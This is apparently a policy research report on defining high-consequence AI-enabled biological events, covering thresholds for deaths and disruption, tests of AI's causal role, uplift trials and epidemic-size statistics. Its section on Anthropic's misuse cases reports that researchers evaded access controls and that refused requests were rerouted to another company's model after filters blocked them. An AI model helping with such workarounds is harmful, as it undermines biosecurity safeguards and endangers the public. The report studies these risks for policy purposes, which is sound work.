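Planners can measure lost service directly by multiplying the number of people affected by the time they go without. Ten thousand homes without power for three days lose 30,000 home-days of power. For a partial failure, engineers add up the gap between normal and actual service over time. If a water system drops to 60 per cent of normal and then recovers steadily over ten weeks, the average gap is 20 per cent, and the total loss equals two weeks of normal supply.

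That total can hide how serious the failure was. A complete stoppage for two weeks has the same total as the ten-week partial failure. But Patel and colleagues note that people survive only about three days without water, compared with three weeks or more without food. A useful measure therefore gives the lowest level of service and how long it lasted, as well as the total loss.

Recovery needs to be measured separately. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues define resilience as the sustained ability to reduce harmful effects and recover quickly from a significant biological incident. One simple option is to measure how long a service takes to return to, say, 95 per cent of its earlier level. This would miss some permanent losses, such as those of pupils who never return after their school reopens.

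#### The UK's impact scores

The UK's National Risk Register covers 89 serious risks and describes a reasonable worst case for each. Under the government's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials score each kind of impact from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combine the scores. The 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3 methodology* used a simple average of five scores: deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact.

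Because three of those five concern disruption in a broad sense, disruption counts for more in the average than deaths and illness do. An event that scores 5 on all three and 1 on deaths and illness averages 3.4, while one that scores 5 on deaths and illness and 1 on the rest averages 2.6. A deadly event could therefore rank below a frightening one even if nobody had decided that fear matters more.

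The UK's current National Risk Register uses seven broad categories of impact. In the UK government's *Risk assessments*, a pandemic has the highest impact score, 5. This works well for comparing a pandemic with a flood, which scores 4, but it leaves no higher score for a pandemic ten times as bad. The lower levels also include serious events. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a cyber attack that disrupts water supplies and causes damage that takes several months to repair. The register rates its impact "moderate", a level that covers up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

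In another of the register's scenarios, failures spread quickly without any disease. Professional Security quotes its description of a cyber attack that cuts off electricity nationwide and disrupts telecommunications, water, sewage, fuel and gas. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the country prepares for consequences common to many risks, such as disruption to essential services, whatever the cause. Much of this planning would therefore apply whether a disease outbreak or a cyber attack shut down a waterworks.

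#### Classifying by critical system

*Classifying global catastrophic risks*, a 2018 University of Cambridge paper by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, classifies scenarios by which critical systems they would affect, how the harm would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. It does not give the scenarios a score.

Two events with the same death toll can need very different preparations. In a pandemic that kills older people while services continue, the main critical system affected is the human body, and the harm spreads by infection. If frightened workers then abandon the power grid, the harm also spreads through the links between services, and a vaccine alone may not restore them. A crop disease affects the food supply first, and the harm spreads among plants, then through trade as countries compete for the remaining food.

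The classification helps planners find such weaknesses, but it doesn't rank the scenarios by severity. An analyst would still need a measure of size to decide whether any of these events was high-consequence.

#### Severity and persistence

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, study scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They distinguish severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, from persistence, which is how difficult it is to stop the harm from continuing. A death count combines or omits these qualities. The researchers found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works. Twelve were concrete enough to compare, and two of those were engineered pandemics.

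Distinguishing severity from persistence would be useful for biological events, but the scores don't do this. The scenarios gave little detail on persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic loss for both. Every scenario therefore has equal severity and persistence scores, and the chart cannot show a brief, severe event or a mild, persistent one.

Their scale is also logarithmic. A loss of one dollar scores 0 and a loss of 550 trillion dollars scores 100, so each tenfold increase in losses adds about 6.8 points. The usual estimate of output lost to COVID-19 would score about 89 and a loss ten times as large about 96, a difference that a reader could easily miss.

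Their definition of persistence also leaves out recovery. They compare the harm to a line of falling dominoes, and persistence measures only how hard it is to stop the line partway. A country could end an outbreak in a month and spend ten years rebuilding its health service. Planners who care about destabilisation would want a third score for recovery.

### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and disrupted the lives and work of many more. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days. The Hart Senate Office Building stayed closed for about three months, and the Supreme Court heard cases in another building. The postal centre in Washington where two of the victims had worked did not reopen for more than two years.

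The FBI put the total damage from the attacks at more than $1 billion, or over $200 million per death. COVID-19 cost about $800,000 in lost output per excess death in 2020 and 2021, so the letters cost about 250 times as much per death. The two figures cover different kinds of cost, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

Stix and colleagues set the threshold for national-level events at about 1.4 billion dollars, based on a US government threshold for cyber attacks on data. The 2001 anthrax letters would probably exceed it, since the 1 billion dollars they cost is worth well over 1.4 billion today. The letters delayed mail and closed some buildings, but food, water and power supplies continued and the country was not destabilised. A disruption threshold based on cost or fear could easily include the letters, whereas one based on the failure of essential services would not.

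### Diseases of crops and livestock

In 2001 Britain had an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs but rarely infects people. The authorities slaughtered more than 6 million animals, closed footpaths across the countryside and postponed a general election by a month. The outbreak cost about 8 billion pounds. A count of deaths from the infection would be zero, even though the outbreak badly disrupted farming and tourism.

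A crop disease can cause mass death without infecting anyone. After a potato disease reached Ireland in 1845, about a million people died of hunger and related illnesses, and at least another million emigrated, from a population of around 8.5 million. Those deaths would count toward a threshold defined by excess deaths, but not toward one defined by deaths from infection with the pathogen.

Using excess deaths only partly solves the problem. Wealthy countries can usually import food or feed less grain to animals, so a failed harvest may cause hunger mainly in poor countries, where death records are less reliable. Hunger may also last beyond a four-year limit. Excess deaths would also understate a disaster in which a government kept its people alive by spending its reserves and rationing food for years.

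### Three ways to add disruption to the threshold

A definition could accept disruption as an alternative to the death count, require both, or combine them in one score. The table below tests these rules on imagined events, with two real ones for comparison. The death threshold is 220 million excess deaths within four years. The disruption threshold is a failure of food, water, power or policing that lasts at least a month and affects a tenth of the world's population, about 830 million people. The disruption threshold and the scores are illustrative.

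The combined score is the average of a score for deaths and a score for disruption, each from 0 to 5, and an event needs at least 4 to qualify. An event that kills 220 million or more people scores 5 for deaths, and each tenfold reduction in deaths lowers that score by one point. An event that meets the disruption threshold scores 5 for disruption, and one that causes widespread shortages but falls just below the threshold scores 4.

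| Event | Deaths alone | Deaths or disruption | Deaths and disruption | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 anthrax letters | No | No | No | No (0.5) |
| COVID-19, 22.1 million deaths | No | No | No | No (3.5) |
| Pandemic kills 230 million, mostly very old people; services continue | Yes | Yes | No | No (3.5) |
| Outbreak kills 5 million; fear stops power and food supplies for 1 billion people | No | Yes | No | Yes (4) |
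| Crop disease causes 40 million deaths; food supplies fail for 900 million people | No | Yes | No | Yes (4.5) |
| Pandemic kills 150 million; widespread shortages fall just short of the threshold | No | No | No | Yes (4) |
| Pandemic kills 300 million; essential services fail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (5) |

Of the rules in the table, only the one that accepts either kind of harm covers both the pandemic among older people and the crop disease. Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold also accepts either deaths or financial losses. A low disruption threshold would include every costly scare, so the level used here requires a basic service to fail for a very large number of people.

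Requiring both suits a study of collapse, and the Johns Hopkins definition similarly requires lasting damage as well as loss of life. But the requirement has a serious flaw as a general rule, because a government could exclude an event that killed 230 million people worldwide from its list of high-consequence events if the power supply kept working.

A score that combines deaths and disruption includes the pandemic with 150 million deaths, which falls a little short on both measures and probably deserves planning. But the result depends on the weight given to each measure, and few readers would notice if an official changed the weights. The score also counts some harm twice. If a blackout kills hospital patients, their deaths raise the death score and the blackout raises the disruption score.

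For a general definition, the best of these rules is the one that accepts either deaths or disruption, provided that analysts report the two separately. They should also record which interruptions governments ordered. School closures ordered by a government harm pupils, but counting them towards the threshold would let a cautious government turn a moderate outbreak into a high-consequence one. A failure of the water supply should count whether the disease, fear or a badly planned lockdown caused it, because households need help in every case.

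## Deciding whether an event was AI-enabled, and when it can be classified

The definition sets a threshold for deaths or disruption and also requires an AI system to have played a part. AI's role is harder to establish than a death toll because it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the AI system. It can take years to determine either an event's size or AI's role in it, but officials often have only weeks to decide.

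### Three tests of AI's role

Under the loosest test, an event is AI-enabled if anyone used AI at any point leading up to it. If a student asked a chatbot to correct the grammar in a laboratory notebook and a sample later leaked, the leak would count. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so before long almost any event involving someone who uses a computer would count.

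Under a much stricter test, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, an event counts as AI-enabled only if it would not have happened without AI. This rules out the grammar correction, but also cases that most people would want to include. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for a biological attack. If one of them used AI to save a year of work, the attack might have happened a year later without it. An investigator would then have to decide whether to treat the earlier outbreak as the same event as the later one.

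The third option is a contribution test, under which an event is AI-enabled if AI made it more likely or more severe. This best fits the usual meaning of "AI-enabled", but without a minimum contribution it would include events in which AI played a trivial part. Suppose a natural pandemic kills 230 million people, 1 million of them because a faulty AI scheduling tool delayed some vaccine deliveries. The pandemic exceeds a threshold of 220 million deaths and AI made it worse, so it would count as a high-consequence AI-enabled event, even though AI caused less than half a per cent of the deaths.

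The but-for and contribution tests both need a baseline, because "without AI" could mean with only the internet, with last year's models, or without one company's model. Peppin and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools allow. They criticise an early study in which students explored attack planning with chatbots, because it had no internet-only comparison group and so could not show how much of the students' progress was due to AI.

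### Comparing risk with and without AI

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, expresses the contribution test as a calculation. He pairs each scenario with a version in which someone uses AI, and defines the risk of each as its probability multiplied by its consequence. AI increases the risk if this product is higher in the version with AI, whether because the event is more likely or because its consequence is greater.

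In an invented example, a particular kind of release would kill 250 million people with or without AI. The chance of it happening in any year is 1 in 10,000 without AI and 3 in 10,000 with it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 250 million | 250 million |
| Average deaths per year | 25,000 | 75,000 |

AI triples the risk without making the worst outcome worse, so an analyst who looked only at whether AI could create a deadlier disease would miss the whole increase. Surveys that ask experts how much AI adds to the annual risk also compare the risk with and without AI.

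If this event occurred in the world with AI, nobody could say for certain whether AI had been necessary. But one in three such events would have happened anyway, so the chance that AI was necessary is two in three. In general, this chance is 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the probability of the event with AI divided by its probability without AI. The formula assumes that AI never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, which may be false, since chatbots sometimes give bad advice.

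An investigator could also use the formula to set a minimum for the contribution test. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the formula's result reaches one half when AI doubles the probability of the event. The investigator could call an event "probably AI-enabled" above that point and "possibly AI-enabled" below it. The matching rule for severity would require AI to account for at least half of the deaths, which would exclude the vaccine-scheduling error.

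#### Walsh's own calculation

Walsh tried the method on data from an OpenAI experiment. OpenAI had asked 100 people to write answers to five planning tasks, and experts scored the answers for accuracy. Half the people used a chatbot and the internet, and half used the internet alone. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities of success and multiplied the five together in 10,000 simulated runs. The average chance of completing all five tasks was 0.5 per cent without the chatbot and 1.7 per cent with it. He assumed that completing all five would lead to 100,000 deaths in both cases, which gave average tolls of 500 and 1,700.

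By the formula above, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that the chatbot was necessary. Yet OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between its two groups. The ratio is large because small gaps at each of five steps are multiplied together. A success rate of about 35 per cent at each step gives 0.5 per cent overall, while 44 per cent gives about 1.7 per cent. If the gap at each step is partly due to chance, multiplying enlarges that error too. Walsh calls the scenario theoretical and warns that writing a plan is different from carrying it out, so the 1,200 extra deaths only illustrate the method.

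He held the death toll fixed because, in his view, nobody had yet shown that AI could reach designs that enough rounds of ordinary laboratory work could not. Consequences also depend on how people respond, and a more severe disease may provoke a faster public health response that saves lives. He therefore recommended assuming equal consequences with or without AI until someone proves otherwise. That was a reasonable starting point in 2024, but an analyst who keeps this assumption can never find that AI pushed an event over the ten-times-COVID threshold by making it larger.

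### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested people in a laboratory instead of on paper. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading language models, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

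The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through most tasks, even when they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

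The formula gives a 30 per cent chance, using that estimate, that AI was necessary for a given success, or 62 per cent using the top of the range. The ratio for the whole core sequence was 1.32 in the same model, so small gains did not obviously multiply from task to task as they do in Walsh's simulation. But the range for that ratio is also wide, and the participants did the tasks separately.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, the AI group became somewhat less confident in the chatbots, while the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

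The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect on the core sequence. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project, so the results don't show that a novice could do the same work alone. They also don't show what a trained biologist could gain. Hong and colleagues say their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

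Several generations of models have also come out since GPT-5, which was itself released six weeks after the trial began. Novices gained much more from AI in the computer-based evaluation from 2026, but that test involved no laboratory work. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

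Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence available in early 2025 and concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is about older systems, but their advice on method still applies. They want researchers to study the whole chain from idea to actual harm, because a large gain at one stage matters little if nearly everyone still fails at another.

Average uplift is a poor guide to a single case, because a trial can show that AI helps one novice in ten without identifying which one. An investigator would need to know what the person involved could already do, what they asked the system and whether they used the answers.

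### The scale of harm that AI tools could support

Hong's trial concerned chatbots and beginners, but specialised biological design tools, which predict or propose proteins and genetic sequences, are more relevant to the severity side of the contribution test. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed three harmful uses of these tools: designing toxins and other molecules, making existing pathogens more harmful, and designing a virus from scratch.

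*AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, a summary of the National Academies committee's findings, reports that no such tool could design a completely new virus. The tools also had limited ability to modify an existing infectious agent in ways that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. The committee recommended watching for new datasets and capabilities that would change this assessment.

Jason Kaelber's October 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks gives a partial update. He writes that AI tools now outperform experts at some design tasks, which lets moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. He still thinks that AI cannot invent a wholly new virus. He also notes that scientists have already grown AI-designed viruses in the laboratory, so he evidently distinguishes "AI-designed" from "wholly new".

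The gain in efficiency may matter more than novelty. Kaelber reports that about half of the proteins researchers design to attach to a chosen target now work, compared with about one in a thousand in 2022. A small team can therefore attempt work that once needed a large one. He expects the cost to keep falling, but also expects the tools to produce cures before they produce harm.

The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, pointed out in 2026 that someone still has to make and test whatever an AI system proposes. Kaelber agrees that AI cannot replace access to biological supplies. However, the division between chatbots and design tools is weakening. Transformer quotes a researcher who expects people to send biological questions to AI agents, which would run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

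If these assessments are right, for now AI would contribute to an event above the ten-times-COVID threshold mainly by making a known kind of catastrophe more likely. Planners would therefore exclude the most plausible cases if they counted an event as AI-enabled only when AI made the disease worse.

### Does "AI-enabled" require intent?

Walsh defines biosecurity risk as the intentional use of an organism or toxin to cause harm. This definition suits his subject, deliberate threats, but it would exclude RAND's "Viral Uplift" scenario because the pandemic in that scenario begins with an accident.

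In that scenario from Shenk and colleagues, states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons after the AI-generated virus escapes. The virus would not exist without AI, so the event passes both the but-for test and the contribution test. Excluding accidental releases would leave out this global pandemic, even though AI was necessary for it.

Intent can also apply to only part of an event, which a single yes-or-no entry for "deliberate" cannot describe. For example, someone might create a dangerous virus on purpose but release it by mistake, or a thief might steal one that a vaccine researcher created with good intentions.

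Intent is worth recording separately because police need it for a prosecution and governments need it to decide whether to retaliate. In the RAND exercises, participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they favored restricting AI models or concentrating on particular threat actors. Restricting a model might help prevent accidents as well as attacks, while tracking hostile groups would not prevent an accident at a careless but legitimate laboratory.

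Participants also disagreed about whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI multiplies what people could already do, it will usually make an attack more likely, and the but-for test will give uncertain answers. The test will be easier to apply if AI makes new kinds of attack possible. Participants did not have to settle this disagreement to rank better biological surveillance and early warning as the greatest need.

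### Classifying an outbreak before it ends

Even with a perfect definition, officials in the second week of an outbreak cannot know how many people will eventually die. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch raised this problem in *If a Global Catastrophic Biological Risk Materializes* (2017), a commentary on the Johns Hopkins definition. He accepts that some disasters would be obvious at once, for example if deaths from a respiratory infection rose sharply across whole cities, but he thinks less obvious beginnings may be more likely overall. The Center for Health Security quotes his view that if one biological event kills 100 million people in the next fifty years, there is a good chance nobody will recognise its size from the start.

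Early death counts can be small, as they were for COVID-19. China had reported 170 deaths when WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. By 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, the worldwide count was still below 4,300, or about 0.06 per cent of the deaths that countries eventually reported.

Waiting is especially dangerous when deaths grow exponentially. If an outbreak has killed 200 people and the toll doubles every week, it takes about twenty weeks to reach the threshold of 220 million. After ten weeks the toll is about 205,000, less than a tenth of a per cent of the threshold. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour and fewer remain to infect, but half the available time could still pass before the death toll looked extraordinary.

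Officials can classify an event by its potential harm, its projected harm or its final harm.

| Basis | What it measures | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential harm | The worst outcome that could plausibly have followed | Before an outbreak or at its start | Includes many events that would never have grown large |
| Projected harm | A forecast for an outbreak already under way | Within weeks, with frequent revisions | Depends on assumptions about the disease and the response |
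| Final harm | The deaths and disruption that occurred | Years later | Comes too late to guide the response |

The Johns Hopkins definition uses potential harm, which is the most cautious basis for classification. But an analyst can imagine how almost any outbreak of a transmissible disease could become a catastrophe, and if every such outbreak counted as high-consequence, the label would no longer help anyone set priorities. An assessment of potential harm should therefore state the assumptions behind the worst case and estimate how likely it was.

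Projections are more informative but can be badly wrong in either direction. In 1976, after an influenza outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, US officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came, and officials ended the campaign after some recipients developed a rare nerve disorder.

Anyone projecting an event's death toll also needs to specify what response they assume. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected about 40 million COVID-19 deaths worldwide that year if nobody took action. People did take action, so the far lower actual toll doesn't show that the projection was wrong. An official who used the no-action figure would have classified the outbreak as more severe than one who assumed lockdowns.

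Waiting to act until an event is more likely than not to exceed the threshold would also be a mistake. A 5 per cent chance of 220 million deaths means an average of 11 million deaths, which is more than all reported deaths from COVID-19. Planners could agree in advance to begin preparations at a much lower probability, and to require a higher one for measures that do serious harm themselves, such as closing schools.

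Final harm is the right basis for checking forecasts and for historical research, but it is a misleading measure of danger. Suppose an AI-designed virus infects forty people and perhaps kills two before health workers contain it within a month. A register based only on final harm would group this event with minor laboratory accidents, and a more effective response would make the event seem less worth studying.

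These bases can coexist in one record, as long as each has its own entry and date. Responders would use the projection, and researchers would later add the final toll without erasing the projection. Historians could then see whether officials' decisions were sensible given the information they had at the time.

### When the origin stays in dispute

The cause of an event may remain uncertain even after its final harm is reasonably clear. In June 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 emerged, a WHO advisory group said that the available evidence favoured spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided information the group had requested.

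Older cases also took years. After the Sverdlovsk release in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president did not acknowledge a military cause until 1992. The FBI closed its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters in 2010, after its main suspect had died without a trial.

To classify an outbreak as AI-enabled, investigators would first have to establish that it began in a laboratory, then find out who did the work, then determine whether an AI system helped. If the person used a commercial chatbot, the company might have records of the conversation. But some services keep no record of what users write, and developers have no records from models that people download and run on their own computers. A lack of records is therefore weak evidence that no one used AI.

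Walsh thinks ordinary methods could in principle arrive at the same designs as AI. If so, even the organism's complete genetic sequence might not show which method produced it.

AI's role in an event might never be proven, so it makes more sense to classify the harm first and treat AI's role as a finding that can change, with a stated level of confidence. An event might be classified as "above the threshold, origin unknown, AI role possible" for years, so there may be no clean count of AI-enabled disasters. Forecasters would have to agree on how to treat unresolved cases before they ask about them, because requiring proof will tend to produce an undercount and accepting suspicion will count some events on the basis of rumour.

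### Recording Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which researchers used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts it found. It did not claim that the researchers intended harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

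| Case | Subject | AI's part, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research on altering chikungunya virus | Filters blocked the initial requests; Claude later helped edit research documents |
| 2 | Early plans for research on avian influenza in mammals | Mainly clerical help with analysis and study design, from weaker models |
| 3 | A grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour |
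| 4 | Venom toxins, with a stated medical purpose | Help with a database and a design program |
| 5 | Redesign of toxins and work on a viral protein | Help with computer-based design and progress reports |

No one is reported to have fallen ill in any of these cases, so none is an incident. "Near miss" is also too strong, because there is no sign that anyone came close to harm. The cases fit best as hazards, but even that classification depends on research whose purpose is uncertain. The orthopoxvirus application, for example, concerned weakening a virus.

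Most of the five also seem unlikely to reach the ten-times-COVID threshold. Toxins don't spread between people, and chikungunya rarely kills. The avian influenza research is more worrying, since a version that spread easily between people could cause a severe pandemic. But Anthropic describes that plan as in its very early phases and judges that Claude's uplift was limited. A record of potential harm should distinguish the avian influenza research from the venom research, even though the harm so far is the same.

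The tests of AI's role also produce different results here. All five cases pass the loosest test because Claude was used in each. In the first, the operators of the service that connected researchers to Claude redirected refused requests to a competitor's model. Without Claude, the research would probably have continued with another company's AI. A but-for test applied to one company at a time would therefore clear all of them, even though AI as a whole might have made a difference. Investigators should compare the event with a world that had no comparable AI, and record each company's part separately.

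The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release and called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity. Anthropic was more careful, saying that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence" of biological threats and that they showed researchers linked to states of concern evading its access controls.

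Small changes in wording can alter such a record as it passes from one source to another. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports the company as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but in Anthropic's text that phrase refers to tests of its models, not to the five cases. A shared register with fixed categories would make such mistakes less likely.

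The number of cases doesn't measure risk either, because Anthropic chose the five as illustrations. In a separate search covering 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The number of cases a company finds also depends on how hard it searches, and it will find none if it keeps no records. If regulators held every disclosure against the company that made it, companies would have a reason to stop searching.

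A useful entry would include the furthest stage the work reached, what the AI system contributed, what, if anything, stopped the work, and the worst outcome that could plausibly have followed. It would list intent as unknown unless there was evidence of it. For Anthropic's first case, the entry would show that filters blocked the original requests but the research continued, which is more useful to someone designing safeguards than the label "disrupted".

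## How the choice of threshold changes estimates of risk

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) saw a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. The same panel's median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. These estimates are compatible because the death threshold for the second event is about 17 million times as high as for the first. But any of them could be reported as "the risk of an AI catastrophe" if the threshold were left out.

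A ten-times-COVID event falls between the two. To convert a risk estimate from one threshold to another, an analyst has to know how quickly events become rarer as they get larger.

### The arithmetic of a power law

Researchers often describe the sizes of epidemics with a power law. If *L* is the smallest death toll the power law covers, the chance that an event kills more than *x* people is (*L*/*x*)^*a*. The exponent *a* determines how quickly this chance falls as *x* grows, so large events are more common when *a* is low.

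If an event has passed some level *u*, the chance that it also passes ten times that level is (*L*/10*u*)^*a* divided by (*L*/*u*)^*a*, which equals 10^(−*a*). *L* and *u* cancel out, so this chance is the same whether the starting level is 10,000 deaths or 7 million.

| Exponent *a* | Share of events at least ten times larger | Their share of expected deaths, with no cap | Average toll of events above 1 million deaths, capped at 8.3 billion |
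|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | Undefined | 181 million |
| 1 | 10% | Undefined | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 32% | 3 million |

Rare events can account for much of the harm. With an exponent of 1.5, events above any level kill an average of three times that level, so events above *u* deaths average 3*u* and those above 10*u* average 30*u*. Only 3.2 per cent of events above *u* also exceed 10*u*, but they contribute about 0.95*u* to the average of 3*u*, or 32 per cent of the deaths.

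With an exponent of 1, there is no finite average. Each tenfold increase in size makes events ten times rarer, so events that kill 10 to 100 million people add as much to expected deaths as those that kill 1 to 10 million, and the total grows without limit as larger bands are included. With an exponent of 0.5, each band adds about three times as much as the one below it, so the total grows even faster.

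World population limits the death toll, so the average is finite, but with a low exponent it depends heavily on that limit. If a disease could kill at most half the population, the average in the top row would fall from 181 million to 128 million. The chance of passing 70 million deaths would not change, which is one advantage of a cut-off over an average.

Small differences in how a disease spreads could produce such a pattern. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the growth rates of epidemics vary far less than their death tolls. If each patient infects 1.5 others instead of two, the twentieth round of infection has about 3,300 new cases instead of a million.

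### Fitting the historical record

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, but a few enormous epidemics raised the mean to 4.9 million. From the 25 or so that killed more than 200,000 people, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62 (they report its inverse, 1.62). At that value, about 24 per cent of epidemics that exceed a given high death toll would kill at least ten times that number.

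The list contains seven epidemics with a central estimate above 7 million deaths, and only one, the Black Death, exceeds 70 million. With so few cases, the exponent is very uncertain. The range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the share of events ten times larger could be anywhere from 42 per cent down to 2 per cent.

An exponent below 1 implies an infinite average death toll, so Cirillo and Taleb capped the toll at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. With that cap, they estimated an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. The average in the historical records is 13.9 million. Their estimate is higher because it allows for epidemics worse than any so far.

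They tested the result by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20 per cent, and separately by leaving out up to seven epidemics. The exponent stayed below 1 in the first test, and the second did not change the overall result. But 20 per cent is a small error for ancient records. Their table lists 25 to 100 million deaths for the sixth-century Plague of Justinian, which is 60 per cent either side of the central estimate.

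Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, fits equally well. This distribution resembles a power law whose exponent rises slowly with size, so the very largest events are rarer than under a fixed exponent and the average is finite. When Corral fitted a power law instead, the exponent rose from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 for those above about 360,000, and passed 1 at the highest cut-offs, as it would if the tolls were log-normal.

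He also criticises the list of epidemics because its only entry between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death, and because it omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Leaving out entries at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct for a record that is missing mostly smaller epidemics.

On Corral's log-normal curve, epidemics that pass a million deaths kill 109 million people on average, compared with 21 million in the records, and he does not conclude that the risk is low. He also gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. If people respond to a large outbreak by reducing the number each patient infects to about one, a simple model of contagion produces one with an exponent of 0.5.

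This dispute makes little difference at the ten-times-COVID threshold. On Corral's log-normal curve, about a quarter of epidemics above 7 million deaths would also exceed 70 million, almost the same share as on Cirillo and Taleb's power law. The two curves diverge at much higher death tolls, so the choice between them mainly affects the estimated average death toll and the estimated risk of events that kill billions.

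#### A larger record with a different measure

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had a known duration and death toll. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, and found an exponent of 0.71 for the most intense epidemics. With that exponent, just under 20 per cent of the epidemics above a given starting level would be at least ten times as intense as that level.

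They also estimated that, at the rate new epidemics appeared between 2000 and 2019, one as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about every 880 years and one as intense as COVID-19 about every 129 years. Interpolating between their results gives roughly one epidemic ten times as intense as COVID-19 every 600 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible in the coming decades, each of these intervals would be about a third as long.

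Many people still quote older figures. Marani and colleagues originally published intervals of 400 and 59 years, then issued the *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The corrected paper's opening summary still gives a 38 per cent chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime, but the recalculated figure in the text is 17 per cent over a hundred years. That figure refers to a COVID-19 without lockdowns or other restrictions, about eight times as intense as the real one.

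Converting an epidemic's intensity into a death toll requires knowing how long the epidemic lasts. If 70 million people died over four years, the intensity would be about 2.1 deaths per thousand people a year. If they all died in one year, it would be 8.4, well above the 5.7 that Marani and colleagues give for the 1918 influenza. They excluded epidemics that vaccines or treatments ended and all epidemics after 1945, so their curve describes how epidemics behaved largely without modern medicine.

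### From natural pandemics to deliberate ones

Neither historical fit is based on deliberate releases, because there have been too few biological attacks to fit a curve to them. None is suspected of having killed 100,000 people. An analyst who applies the exponent from natural outbreaks to deliberate attacks assumes that both have the same distribution of sizes.

There is little reason to expect the sizes of deliberate attacks to follow a smooth curve. Attackers with a particular enemy have a reason to avoid a pandemic, while someone who wants to kill as many people as possible would avoid a small event, so the sizes could form two separate clusters. Attackers, unlike viruses that cross from animals to people, can also change their plans when defences improve.

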